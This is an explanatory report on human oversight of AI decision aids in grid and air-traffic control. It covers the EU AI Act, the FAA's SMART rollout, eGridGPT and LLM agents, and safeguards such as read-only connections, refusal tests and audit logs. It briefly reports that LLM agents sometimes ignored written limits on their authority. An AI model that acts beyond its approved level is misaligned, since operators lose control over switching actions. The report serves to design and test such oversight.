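The article requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight has to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

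- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much, which the article calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state.

A separate article of the Act requires companies that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A stop button provided by the supplier is therefore not enough to meet the Act's aims, and the grid company must also assign trained people to oversee the system.

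The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), the change took effect on 27 July. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU product-safety law. The Act's requirements apply to aircraft and air traffic systems separately, through EASA's rules.

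The requirement to remain aware of automation bias is sensible but easy to meet badly, as a company might by adding a slide about over-reliance to its induction course. In Bahner and colleagues' study, all the students received an explicit warning, and 80% of those who received nothing more missed the first silent failure. Experiencing failures is a much better way for operators to gain the awareness that the article requires.

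Johnsen and Park consider "meaningful human control" a more useful goal than oversight. They define it as the ability of a whole system of people, technology and organisation to remain under human control and avoid accidents, within the limits of human abilities. The difference matters most for staffing and time. A company that has one operator supervise forty lines in a storm has not given that person meaningful control, even if the display is clear and the stop button works.

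### When the human check is only nominal

Some critics think that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that such policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests otherwise. An agency can then adopt a flawed system and avoid responsibility for the harm by pointing to the person who approves its decisions. In *Humanwashing* (2026), Wilson, Swana and colleagues compare this with greenwashing, in which a company makes a product sound better for the environment than it is. They argue that the phrase "human in the loop" often conceals how little the human can do.

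They also describe a legal incentive for organisations to add a person to an automated process, which lets them avoid some protections in EU data law that apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing. The rule concerns decisions about individuals, so it has little bearing on circuit breakers, but suppliers have a similar reason to describe a grid decision aid in modest terms.

Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies as evidence that people do not automatically improve a system. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone, with losses mainly in decision tasks. Combining them lowered performance when the AI was better than the people, but raised it when the people were better. These averages come from many fields and do not show that control-room checks fail. A combination can also beat unaided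 people and still fall short of the AI alone. Even so, a company can't assume that its own check adds value.

It can calculate that value by comparing the operators' results with what would have happened if the aid had carried out every recommendation. In the invented example, an aid that is wrong in 1% of 1,000 cases would cause 10 errors by itself. Operators stop 4 of these, but they also make 4 errors by departing from right recommendations. The total with the human check is therefore still about 10:

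| | Carry out every recommendation | Operator decides |
|---|---|---|
| Errors when the aid is right | 0 | 4 |
| Errors when the aid is wrong | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 10 | 10 |
| Total if errors from wrong advice count five times | 50 | 34 |

If all errors are equally serious, the check in this example adds work and delay without reducing the total number of errors. It is worth having if following wrong advice does five times as much harm as other errors. If failure training also lowered the share of wrong recommendations that operators follow from 60% to 30%, the unweighted total would fall to 7 and the weighted total to 19. The company can estimate these figures from its simulator sessions and from reviews of live cases in which operators overruled the aid.

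The numbers need some context. Wilson and colleagues suggest asking who takes part in a decision, what they can see, when they can intervene, and whether their intervention has any real effect. For form C, a company could look for specific evidence on each point:

- Operators have enough time for a full check, even on a busy shift.
- They can consult a source that does not depend on the aid's own data.
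- When they reject a recommendation, the network follows their decision, and nobody penalises them for a reasonable rejection that turns out to be wrong.
- They accept right recommendations much more often than wrong ones.

The company can check the last point with the planted errors in its simulator tests.

If operators accept nearly every recommendation, right or wrong, the company should treat form C as an aid that selects and carries out actions, regardless of its label in the contract. The company should then either apply the safeguards for form D, including tight limits on which breakers the aid may recommend and an automatic fallback, or withdraw the recommendations until its operators can check them.

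## Staged introductions in air traffic management and electricity grids

On 21 September 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began using an AI tool called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) to plan air traffic around Washington. Seven weeks later, it extended the tool to the whole country. The introduction of SMART raises five questions: which types of automation it performs, what its owner tested first, who took part in the design, how its use expands and what would stop it. The first two also apply to GridOptions, an aid for relieving congestion on the Dutch high-voltage electricity grid.

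### What SMART does

Airlines can schedule more flights into an hour than an airport or a stretch of airspace can handle, and bad weather lowers that limit. According to *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the FAA's announcement of the software contract, the data needed to foresee such problems sits in separate systems, so staff often work from many screens and spreadsheets. The agency and the airlines also plan from different data, according to the FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*. Both may discover a problem only when a flight is at the gate or already in the air.

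SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing. It predicts where demand will exceed capacity and updates its forecasts and planning recommendations as conditions change. According to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*, its planning range extends hours, days and even weeks ahead. It is meant to reduce delays and cancellations rather than to improve safety.

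The users are traffic managers, who look after the airspace as a whole, as the supplier's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, explained in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*. Controllers keep individual aircraft safely apart, and SMART does not take over any of that work. A task table for the tool therefore needs two columns:

| Part of the work | Planning traffic flows | Separating aircraft |
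|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | SMART combines the data | Controllers, with their existing systems |
| Analysis | SMART forecasts demand and capacity | Controllers, with their existing systems |
| Selection | SMART recommends, people decide | Controllers |
| Implementation | People | Controllers |

According to *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026), FAA specialists at a SMART centre in Washington review the data and send scheduling recommendations to the agency's national command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The command centre forwards them to the facilities responsible for the affected airspace, where local managers decide whether to act.

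Review by three offices doesn't necessarily provide three independent checks. Suppose that each office, checking on its own, would let through 60% of wrong recommendations, the figure from the invented example of form C. If all three checked independently, about 22% would get through (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). If the second and third offices assumed that the first had already checked, the figure would stay at 60%. It would also stay high if all three relied on the same faulty weather data.

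### Better information or recommendations

At the launch, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that SMART would not manage the airspace but would provide "better information, better data" to the people who do. That description fits form A or B of the grid aid. However, the FAA's launch announcement, *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Delivers State-of-the Art Air Traffic Control*, says the platform uses its data streams "to produce recommendations". In MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports*, the agency said that its staff review all of SMART's recommendations and that local leadership can accept or decline them.

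On that account, SMART crosses the action-selection boundary and belongs with form C. It would be at level 1B on EASA's scale, which does not bind the FAA.

Some descriptions, such as Pope's, leave it unclear whether SMART or the specialists work out the new routes. Pope writes that SMART helps planners find opportunities to reroute flights, and that the specialists send the recommendations. If the specialists work out the routes themselves, SMART only does analysis for them, though the FAA's own wording makes this less likely. The distinction makes little difference to local managers, because they receive a finished proposal either way and may not have compared any other routes.

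Duffy and Buckendorf both stressed that people make the decisions. This is a fair answer to the fear that software will direct aircraft, but it doesn't show how well a manager can judge a recommendation. Buckendorf compared SMART to a chess aid that lets managers see four or five moves ahead. A player who can't see that far without help can't easily tell whether the suggested move is good, which is the problem Bainbridge described in 1983. Managers can still check parts of a recommendation, such as whether the new route is open and whether the sector it crosses has enough staff.

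SMART also has advantages that form C lacks in a sudden overload. Planning hours ahead leaves time to check a plan, and managers can usually change it until the flight departs. A poor route will mostly waste time and fuel, since controllers still keep the aircraft apart.

However, a reroute moves traffic into another controller's sector. If SMART overestimates what that sector can handle, the controller there gets more aircraft without having seen the recommendation. A test that covers only the traffic managers would miss this effect, so the FAA would also need to measure workload in the sectors that receive the rerouted flights.

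### Testing before and after the launch

The Air Current reported that FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford was personally leading the project and that three companies, Palantir, Thales and Air Space Intelligence, were competing for it. Air Space Intelligence won the contract, worth nearly $876 million over 12 years, on 22 June 2026. Limited operations began 91 days later at the three large airports that serve Washington.

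The company's similar product, Flyways AI, was already helping flight dispatchers at Alaska Airlines and other carriers, which is some evidence that the software can handle live data. But a dispatcher plans for one airline, while an FAA traffic manager has to balance the demands of all of them, so good results in dispatching don't establish the error rate in traffic management.

Representative Don Beyer, whose Virginia district includes Reagan National Airport, objected that the FAA should not use his constituents as "guinea pigs for an unproven AI air traffic control system". The phrase overstates what SMART controls, but that doesn't answer his complaint that the system was unproven. Buckendorf replied that much of the scepticism came from not knowing the technology, and invited critics to see it. By 2 October, Beyer had spoken with Bedford. He called the conversation good, and it eased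 some of his worries, according to Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*.

On 9 October, more than two dozen other members of Congress sent the FAA a letter asking it to suspend the Washington rollout until it had answered questions about safety evaluations, training and oversight. AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* reports that they also asked for details of a planned 90-day evaluation and the standards that SMART had to meet before it went nationwide. Those standards correspond to the gate described for the grid aid. *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool* (Ryan, 2026) reported on the letter on 13 October.

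That same day, 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA's AI-Based Air Traffic Tools* lists their questions, including how the FAA assessed the risks and whether it had set measurable standards for safety, effectiveness and reliability.

They also feared that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information". "Hallucinate" usually refers to language models inventing facts, but the FAA describes SMART as a tool for predictive analysis. The more obvious risk is a wrong forecast, which can look just as convincing as an invented fact.

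They also objected that the FAA had started in congested airspace instead of somewhere simpler. Mistakes matter more around Washington, but a quiet region would produce few of the problems SMART is meant to solve. Shadow operation avoids this choice because it can collect cases in the busiest airspace without affecting any flight.

On 1 December, Bedford told a House subcommittee about a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, forcing 19 flights bound for Reagan National to divert. He said SMART's predictions could have helped planners find other routes. The FAA could test this by running SMART on only the data available on the morning of the storm and recording what it would have recommended and when. It should do the same for days when a storm threatened but never arrived, so that the test counts the unnecessary reroutes SMART might have caused as well as the diversions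 it might have prevented.

### Who took part in the design

The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, said at the launch that it had "not been involved in the design, testing, or implementation of SMART". According to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, the union said it therefore could not yet judge the tool's effect on the workforce.

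The airlines had a larger part. Delta's chief executive said that his company was "actively engaged in the development process", according to ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool*, and the heads of American and Southwest also mentioned their work with the FAA. Airlines know what a delay costs them and which routes their aircraft can fly, but they are less likely to know how a controller copes when several rerouted flights enter an already busy sector.

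Some individual controllers or traffic managers may have tried the tool, since the union's statement does not rule this out. The lawmakers who requested the audit also hedged, writing that frontline staff "apparently" had little or no input and had received limited training. Even a little early testing with users can be worthwhile, as the ACAT test showed with a single participant.

The case for involving controllers is weaker because SMART is separate from their own systems, but it still holds because SMART, if it works as intended, changes how many aircraft reach each controller and when. Dave Riley, a former FAA controller, expected the tool to be useful but doubted that it would do much about the shortage of controllers. If the forecasts treat a sector's staffing as adequate when its controllers are tired from mandatory overtime, those controllers are well placed to point it out.

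### From three airports to 22 centres

At the launch, Duffy promised a slow rollout and suggested that passengers might not notice a difference by Christmas. On 10 November, the FAA expanded SMART to the airspace of all 22 US en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports. This was day 50 of the planned 90-day validation period, as 24 House Democrats pointed out in a letter on 24 November.

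The FAA reported that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights by then, with average savings of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That comes to between three and four flights a day, and total savings of 30 hours and about 14,000 gallons. These results are useful for a tool meant to reduce delays, but they are weak grounds for expanding it nationwide.

One reason is that there were only 180 reroutes. Even if all of them had been good, the formula used for the grid aid would still allow an error rate of up to 1.65%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because one storm can cause many reroutes, which are then not independent cases. The 180 also include only recommendations that people carried out, so the number of good reroutes among them is a poor measure of how often SMART was wrong before the reviewers removed its mistakes.

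The savings are estimates, since nobody can observe how long a rerouted flight would have taken on its original route. An average per rerouted flight also leaves out the effect on other flights. If 10 flights each save 10 minutes but their new route delays 25 other flights by 4 minutes each, the network saves no time overall.

The figures cover flights and fuel, not the performance of the traffic managers. To judge SMART as a decision aid, the FAA would need to know how often managers accept its correct recommendations, how often they accept its wrong ones, and how well they plan when the tool is unavailable. It would also need to compare them with managers who work without SMART under similar conditions, since experienced staff would have found some of the 180 reroutes themselves.

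Bedford defended the expansion at the December hearing. According to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*, he said that aviation stakeholders had asked to test the tool on routes outside the capital region, and that the FAA was still validating it with airlines. His argument has some merit, because more regions provide more cases and more kinds of weather, and the FAA gave SMART no new authority when it enlarged the area.

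Enlarging the area changes the conditions in which the aid works. A few weeks of autumn use around Washington cannot show how SMART performs in a Chicago blizzard or how managers elsewhere respond to its advice. The FAA could have kept the live recommendations in Washington until day 90 while running SMART at other centres without showing managers its output. That would have produced much of the same evidence about its forecasts without affecting flights. The FAA could also have added two or three centres at a time, which would have made it easier to find the cause of a problem and left some centres for comparison.

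### What would stop SMART

A local manager can turn down any single recommendation, but it is less clear what result would make the FAA withdraw the tool or return it to a smaller area. When Representative Hank Johnson asked Bedford what benchmarks would show whether SMART was ready to expand, Bedford did not name a specific one. He replied that the FAA had embedded a safety officer in the project and that the software was separate from the controllers' systems.

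A safety officer can notice problems that no one thought to count, although the officer's influence depends on whether they have the authority to stop the rollout. The separation limits the damage from a breakdown because controllers would still have the equipment they need to keep aircraft apart. Neither measure sets a rate of bad recommendations at which the FAA would return to the previous step.

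Three days after the expansion, a telecommunications failure led to a nationwide ground stop of nearly five hours. An estimated 1.5 million passengers had flights cancelled, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*. AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* reports that the FAA ruled out SMART as a contributor because the tool does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. The timing alone is no reason to doubt the FAA's conclusion.

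The failure did give the lawmakers reason to ask what would happen if SMART itself went down. Traffic managers have recent experience of planning without it, but that may change because SMART is part of Flow Management Data and Services, a larger platform that will replace the FAA's ageing system for managing traffic flow. In June, the supplier expected to deploy both fully within 24 months, according to FedScoop's *FAA brings on AI, software partner for ATC modernization*. Once the old system is gone, managers will need another way to plan during an outage. The FAA should test that method with the new platform switched off before retiring the old system.

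According to CNA, the November letter also mentioned reports of possible reprisals against FAA staff who had questioned whether such a fast rollout was safe. The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would reply to the lawmakers directly. If the reports are true, they also affect the validation of SMART, because staff who expect trouble for criticising the tool will report fewer of its mistakes. A low number of complaints would then be poor evidence that it works well.

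The FAA has said that SMART has no role in separating aircraft and leaves controllers' procedures unchanged. Representative Rick Larsen, who led the November letter, argued that if this were true, aviation unions would be saying the same, but they were saying the opposite. The disagreement doesn't establish which side is right, but the FAA could help settle the matter by publishing controllers' workload and procedures before and after the expansion.

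### GridOptions and the time available to check

TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, has a decision aid called GridOptions that resembles form C more closely than SMART does. It recommends switching actions to relieve congestion that TenneT expects for the next day. Rerouting power this way can spare a grid company from paying power stations to change their output.

No operator can compare every combination of open and closed breakers. Twenty breakers allow 2²⁰ combinations, or more than a million, and most real networks have far more than twenty. But an operator who receives one proposed combination can run a standard network calculation to see whether every line stays within its limit. The operator can therefore check that a recommendation is safe, but not that it is the best one. At a gate between stages, the company should measure safety and quality separately, since a safe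 but mediocre recommendation costs money, while an unsafe one may cause an overload.

Planning a day ahead leaves time for this calculation, but the forecast may be out of date by the time of the switching. Suppose the aid recommends a switching action that should leave a line carrying 380 of its 400 megawatts at noon the next day. If stronger wind than forecast adds 30 megawatts, the same action will overload the line. The recommendation was correct for the data available the day before, but an operator who follows it without repeating the calculation will cause the overload. Planted errors for a day-ahead aid should therefore include plans that were correct when the operator approved them but had become wrong by an hour before the switching.

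An aid of this kind can also become riskier without moving to a later type of automation. A company that is satisfied with day-ahead recommendations might want them a few hours ahead, and then during live operation. All of these versions recommend and none of them acts, but the operator's task changes:

| Recommendation arrives | Main weakness | What to test before using it |
|---|---|---|
| A day ahead | Weather and demand may change | Whether operators recheck the plan before switching |
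| A few hours ahead | Less time to compare alternatives | Whether operators still catch unsafe actions on a busy shift |
| Minutes ahead | A full check may take too long | Whether the slowest crew can check and act in time |

Wrong recommendations may do more harm under time pressure, so good results in day-ahead planning are poor evidence of how an aid will perform in live operation, even if the software is the same. Each move to a shorter planning horizon should count as a new deployment step with its own approval gate.

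The same caution applies to SMART, whose range runs from weeks down to hours. A traffic manager has time on Monday to reject a poor schedule for a Friday flight, but may not have time to examine a new route when a storm is forty minutes away.

For either aid, the most useful evidence would come from comparing how experienced staff plan with correct advice, with incorrect advice and with none. The ACAT test was too small to provide this evidence for grid operators. A grid company could collect it fairly cheaply for a day-ahead aid. It could ask two planners to plan the same day, one with the aid and one without, and then calculate how each plan would have performed under the day's actual conditions.

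## General-purpose assistants that work at several levels

A grid company could install one general-purpose assistant instead of buying separate programs for forecasts, recommendations and switching. Operators would type what they want to know or do. Such an assistant is usually a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce language) connected to the company's data and software.

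Suppose the load on line 14 is climbing, and an operator types four requests to an assistant within a minute. The first is "Show the load on line 14", and the assistant displays a reading of 360 out of 400 megawatts. When the operator asks "Why is it rising?", the assistant answers that a parallel line is out for repair and that line 14 will pass its limit at 14:40. When the operator asks "What should I do?", it recommends opening breaker 7. The operator types "do it", and the assistant opens the breaker.

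The operator has gone from form A to form D without leaving the screen. A company that introduced these functions as separate deployment steps would have to pass four gates between the display and execution on approval, but here nobody passed any. The last request is also riskier than a click on a button labelled "open breaker 7", because the assistant has to work out what "it" means. If its recommendation mentioned two breakers, or a colleague had just asked about another line in the same window, the assistant could open the wrong breaker.

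### What stops working

The task table is designed for single-purpose aids, which do the same part of a task each time. The assistant's entry would change with every request, and the wording of a request doesn't reliably show which type of automation the answer will involve. An operator who asks only for the load on line 14 may also get a suggestion to open breaker 7. The company therefore has to classify what the assistant produces and can do, rather than what operators ask for.

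A single accuracy figure also becomes misleading. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, 900 ask for readings, 80 for explanations and 20 for recommendations. The assistant gets 0.1% of the readings, 2% of the explanations and 15% of the recommendations wrong. That is 5.5 errors on average, so the supplier can truthfully advertise more than 99% accuracy, although about one recommendation in seven is wrong. Even if the assistant got all 20 recommendations right, its true error rate for recommendations could still be almost 14%.

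An operator who has received 500 correct readings from an assistant may also believe its first recommendation, but the experiments with single-purpose aids don't establish this. In the closest one, by Bahner and colleagues, students who had seen the aid's alarm fail did not come to distrust its diagnoses. Trust may or may not spread more easily than distrust when an assistant gives all its answers in the same window and the same confident tone.

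A company could test this by giving the same wrong recommendation to two groups of operators. One group would get it from the assistant that had answered their simple questions correctly for a month, and the other from a separate tool. If 60% of the first group and 40% of the second followed the recommendation, the test would need about 97 operators per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few companies employ that many operators, so several would have to run the test together.

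Explanations can also influence which remedy an operator chooses, even when the assistant recommends nothing. *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) describes how grid operators usually decide. They pick up cues from their displays, match them to a pattern they know from earlier events, check it with a simulation and then act. An assistant that answers "why is it rising?" supplies the pattern for them. "Demand is rising because of the heat" and "a parallel line is out for repair" may both be true, but the first answer makes an operator think of waiting for the evening, and the second of calling the repair crew.

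Finally, an update to the language model can change every function at once. Updating a separate forecasting tool leaves the switching program as it was, but an update meant to improve a general-purpose assistant's summaries may also change which breaker it recommends. If the supplier updates the model every month, the company can never finish a ten-week shadow operation on the version it is using. The company needs a contract that lets it keep each version until it has tested the next.

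### The eGridGPT concept

Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *eGridGPT*, proposed an assistant of this kind for electricity control rooms. Most of them work at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), now the National Laboratory of the Rockies. They argue that operators need help because the grid is becoming less predictable and the rules are hard to search in a hurry. The North American reliability standards alone ran to 1,926 pages.

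In one design, a language model receives an operator's question and live grid data, then drafts possible responses. A digital twin, which simulates the grid using the current network model and measurements, tests the drafts, and the operator sees only the workable ones. Operators can add a complication, such as a failed communication link, and have the system simulate the options again. The system discards any that could cause a serious disruption, such as a major outage, and the operator chooses from the rest.

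The simulation is a useful safeguard because a language model can produce a convincing switching plan that violates the laws of physics. But it won't catch an error in the data that the language model and the simulation share, such as a network model that still shows a line in service after a crew took it out. The filter also removes some options before the operator sees them, so eGridGPT does part of the action selection even when the operator makes the final decision.

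Choi and colleagues leave that final decision to a human because eGridGPT is not legally accountable and cannot carry out its suggestions automatically. The second reason is only a feature of the design, and later plans are less clear about it. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), published six months later, describes an "orchestrator" that decides which program to run next. The orchestrator could write its own code to analyse a disturbance, and then more code to run calculations for changing the output of power stations or "possibly to implement a switching operation".

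The only result in the original eGridGPT report comes from office work. Control rooms and planning departments often use different names for the same equipment, and staff can spend weeks matching the names. A language model produced its matches within a minute. When the researchers used these matches to simulate one disturbance, the power flow and frequency came close to those from the control room's own model. The time saved is useful, but the result doesn't show how often eGridGPT would recommend the wrong breaker or whether an operator would notice.

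In *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, Kroposki presents a later alarm tool based on the same work. In an example on his slides, an operator asks the tool to check the alarms and run simulations. It reports missing measurements and offers to restart the communication link. It then reports overloaded lines and offers to repeat the power flow calculation. Finally, it reports a falling frequency and offers to redispatch (change the output of power stations). The operator answers each offer with "Y" or "N".

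The first two offers, restarting the link and repeating the calculation, restore and analyse information, but the third, changing the output of power stations, acts on the grid. An operator who has just typed "Y" twice without harm may type it a third time out of habit. Kroposki doesn't specify whether the last "Y" would send the command or only prepare it, and a company would have to settle that before anyone used the tool.

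His slides also name "fully automated" orchestration of the digital twin and eGridGPT as the next step. This may mean automating the simulations rather than the grid itself, although he also lists more automation in emergencies as a function of future control rooms. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) shows the alarm tool running on local computers. It lists extreme cases that the AI has never trained on as one of the remaining obstacles. Because emergencies are likely to contain such cases, they are a poor place to start automating.

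An assistant with a language interface can have a narrower scope. ChatGrid, from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, corresponds to form A because it turns typed questions into pictures of the power grid. According to CleanTechnica (2024), it used synthetic data, and its developers wanted feedback from operators before building a version for control rooms.

### Language models that choose and act

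Researchers have also tested language models as agents, which choose a series of actions and use other software to carry them out. For electricity grids, the usual test is Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a family of simulated grids that began as a competition. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) explains the test's central measure, the ratio of a line's load to its limit. The agent can relieve a heavily loaded line by changing the connections inside substations, much as form C's recommendations would.

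In the 2022 version, an agent that does nothing scores 0, and one that does worse can fall to –100. Keeping the grid running through every scenario earns 80 points, and a score of 100 also requires the lowest energy losses and operating costs. Five of the specialised agents in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) averaged between 37 and 42. They kept the grid running much longer than an agent that does nothing, but were still far from completing every scenario.

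Those agents do only this job. According to *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026), the leading entries have become more specialised since 2019, moving from basic reinforcement learning towards planned training sequences and searches that test actions in simulation first. In *Toward An Explainable Electric Power Grid Operation Assistant Using Large Language Models*, Ravichandran (2025) instead gave the task to language-model agents, some of which could use other software tools. The agents struggled in steady operation but did better in scenarios where they had to explore different actions.

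Limited computing power restricted Ravichandran's choice of model and the length of the scenarios, so the thesis gives little evidence of what the best models of 2026 could do. The model's uneven performance still matters for testing, because an assistant that finds a good remedy during a cascade of failures may disturb a grid that needs no action, and an average score would not show this.

Newer designs leave the calculations to other software. *Semantic Reasoning Meets Numerical Precision* (Zhang, 2025) describes a system that combines language models with reinforcement learning and is intended to detect and correct violations of grid limits autonomously. Argonne National Laboratory describes GridMind, in which language models coordinate several specialised agents. One of GridMind's developers says that all its numbers and recommendations come from tested tools. This should prevent made-up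 figures, but the language model still has to interpret the task and connect the analyses. If it runs a reliable program with line 7 in service when that line is out for repair, the calculation will be correct but won't describe the actual grid.

In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) built one framework for industrial plants that both plans recovery from faults and controls processes continuously. They believe such frameworks can offer "both flexible assistance and full autonomy". A language model proposes an action, a simulation carries it out, and a checker rejects it if it breaks a limit. After a rejection, the model gets an explanation of the error and tries again. If it finds no valid action within a fixed number of attempts, control passes to a cautious backup program or a person.

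In a planning test, the model had to find a route from a fault back to normal operation on each of 180 randomly generated maps of a plant's possible states and the permitted moves between them. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, found a valid route every time within five corrections. In a separate test, a language model adjusted two small laboratory heaters to hold an average temperature despite disturbances, and did about as well as a standard feedback controller.

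These results show that a checker can make a language model much more useful, since the model's first proposals were not always valid, but not that the model could run a plant. A route that is valid on a random map may still be slow or damaging in a real plant, and two small heaters are much easier to control than a reactor during an alarm flood. Vyas and Mercangöz report that the models sometimes failed to follow instructions and only roughly approximated the physics. They also tested planning and heater control separately, so their experiments don't show what happens when one assistant has to switch between the two.

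### Control-room tests and suppliers' claims in 2026

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory came closer to a control-room trial in July 2026, when it announced tests of AI tools with Amazon Web Services. According to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*, the tools combine machine learning with explicit knowledge of how a grid works and are meant to help with decisions such as where to shut off power during a wildfire. The partners planned to try different scenarios in the laboratory's own operations centre, which is a sensible place to plant wrong recommendations. However, the announcement reports no results, and the tests would not involve a live grid.

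Suppliers already sell assistants with several functions. Emerson's *What Is AI‑Assisted Operation in Power Plants?* describes a "virtual advisor" that finds documents, detects unusual behaviour, suggests causes and recommends corrective actions. Emerson says the AI does not control the process directly and people keep full oversight. Even if both are true, the advisor crosses the action-selection boundary because it recommends actions. Emerson is also adding agents for work such as start-up and alarm management.

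Emerson also advertises the advisor as continuously improving through plant data and its interactions with users. If that means its answers change while it is in service, test results from January may no longer apply in June. Buyers should ask what changes, who approves the changes and whether the plant can return to an earlier version.

### Remedies and their costs

EASA rates an assistant by its highest-level function, so the whole assistant would be at level 2A or higher even on a day when operators only used it to look up loads. This rule is simple, and a supplier can't avoid it by calling the product a search tool. But it could delay a harmless look-up function for years while the company gathers evidence about switching.

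The company can get more use from the assistant by approving each function separately, with its own tests and permissions. The table applies this to the four requests, using the ceiling the company set earlier for an overload expected in half an hour.

| Request | Evidence needed | What the assistant may do |
|---|---|---|
| "Show the load on line 14" | Readings match the sensors, and the assistant marks old or missing ones | Read measurements |
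| "Why is it rising?" | Explanations match network calculations, and operators catch planted wrong ones | Also read the maintenance list and run simulations |
| "What should I do?" | Remedies pass their own error test, and operators reject planted wrong ones | Also recommend an action and show an alternative, except during storm warnings |
| "Do it" | None yet, because execution is above the ceiling | Nothing; the operator opens the breaker from the usual screen |

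The company might begin with the first two rows and add the third a year later. Some people who work on these systems favour a similar separation. When suppliers asked whether to build AI into their existing software or connect it from outside, Choi (2025) replied in *AVEVA PI System + AI* that AI applications should be modular. The second NREL report also suggests certifying AI for specific applications and having it pass the exam that human operators take. According to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*, the US research institute EPRI is developing a shared risk framework with autonomy levels and tiers of use. More than 25 organisations have joined as founding members, so smaller companies may eventually not have to develop their own framework.

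The main drawback is the extra testing, since each row needs its own test cases and the company may have to repeat all of them after a model update. Separate approval also works only if the company can keep the functions apart, and some boundaries are much easier to enforce than others.

Execution is the easiest level to block. An assistant with a read-only connection can receive measurements but cannot send commands, whatever the operator types. The restriction must also cover any code the assistant writes, because a program running under an engineer's account might have permissions the assistant lacks. Operators lose the few seconds that automatic switching would save, which matters little when an overload is half an hour away.

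A read-only connection doesn't stop the assistant from recommending actions, because explanations and recommendations need largely the same data. To prevent recommendations, the company has to instruct the assistant to refuse to give them, or put a separate filter on its answers. Vyas and Mercangöz used written instructions to limit each agent's authority and still found that agents sometimes failed to follow instructions, so instructions alone may not keep an assistant at its approved level.

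The company should therefore test refusals like any other function. It could ask the assistant several hundred questions about readings and causes, and count the answers that contain an unrequested remedy. It would need 299 answers with no such remedy to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of answers contain one. Some questions should be rushed and badly worded, since operators will type that way during a storm.

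Refusals can cause problems even when they work as intended. A strict filter might withhold the emergency procedure for an overload when an operator urgently needs it, because the document lists actions. One solution is to let the assistant display a procedure that the operator has named, but to treat choosing one for the operator as a recommendation. Operators can also get around a refusal by asking what would happen if they opened breaker 5, then breaker 6, then breaker 7. This is a lesser concern because they still propose and compare the remedies themselves.

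Visibly different modes make changes of level harder to miss. The assistant could show readings in one panel and recommendations in another, with the recommendations in a different colour and a line stating that the operator must check them. If the company ever lets the assistant execute actions, "do it" should open a confirmation screen that names the breaker and shows the expected loads, so that the operator knows what they are approving. Extra screens take time, and people can forget which mode they are in, so the company has to test this design with alarms sounding as well.

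A company can use logs to check whether operators use the assistant as intended. Suppose the company approved the assistant only for looking up information, but in a third of their questions during storms, operators ask it what to do. Then either they need a recommendation tool or they have too few colleagues to consult. Choi and colleagues planned audit logs for eGridGPT that would record the time of each outcome and whether it came from the system or the operator. A useful log would also record the data the assistant read, the model version and what the operator did next.

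Such records still seem to be uncommon. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), an expert said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. This is one person's estimate, but a company can check its own position in an afternoon by trying to retrace a recommendation from last month. Logs need staff to review them, and operators may stop asking honest questions if managers use the logs to judge them. Logs also show a problem only after it has happened, so they can't replace a read-only connection.

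These remedies work best together. The read-only connection blocks execution, separate tests cover the remaining functions, and the logs show whether the assistant has started doing work that nobody approved. If the company can start with only one, it should choose the read-only connection, because it doesn't depend on the language model or the operator behaving as expected.

### Whether control work should use only narrow tools

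A company could avoid most of these problems by keeping general-purpose assistants out of the control room. US Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy suggested something close to this for air traffic control in September 2026. He said the work would rely on AI that gives controllers information, not on "the most complicated AI" (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy*). He also distinguished the tools his department was considering from the advanced general-purpose models that had raised wider safety concerns. In April he had told CBS News that AI would be a tool and would not replace controllers (*Transportation Secretary Duffy on concerns of AI replacing air traffic controllers*).

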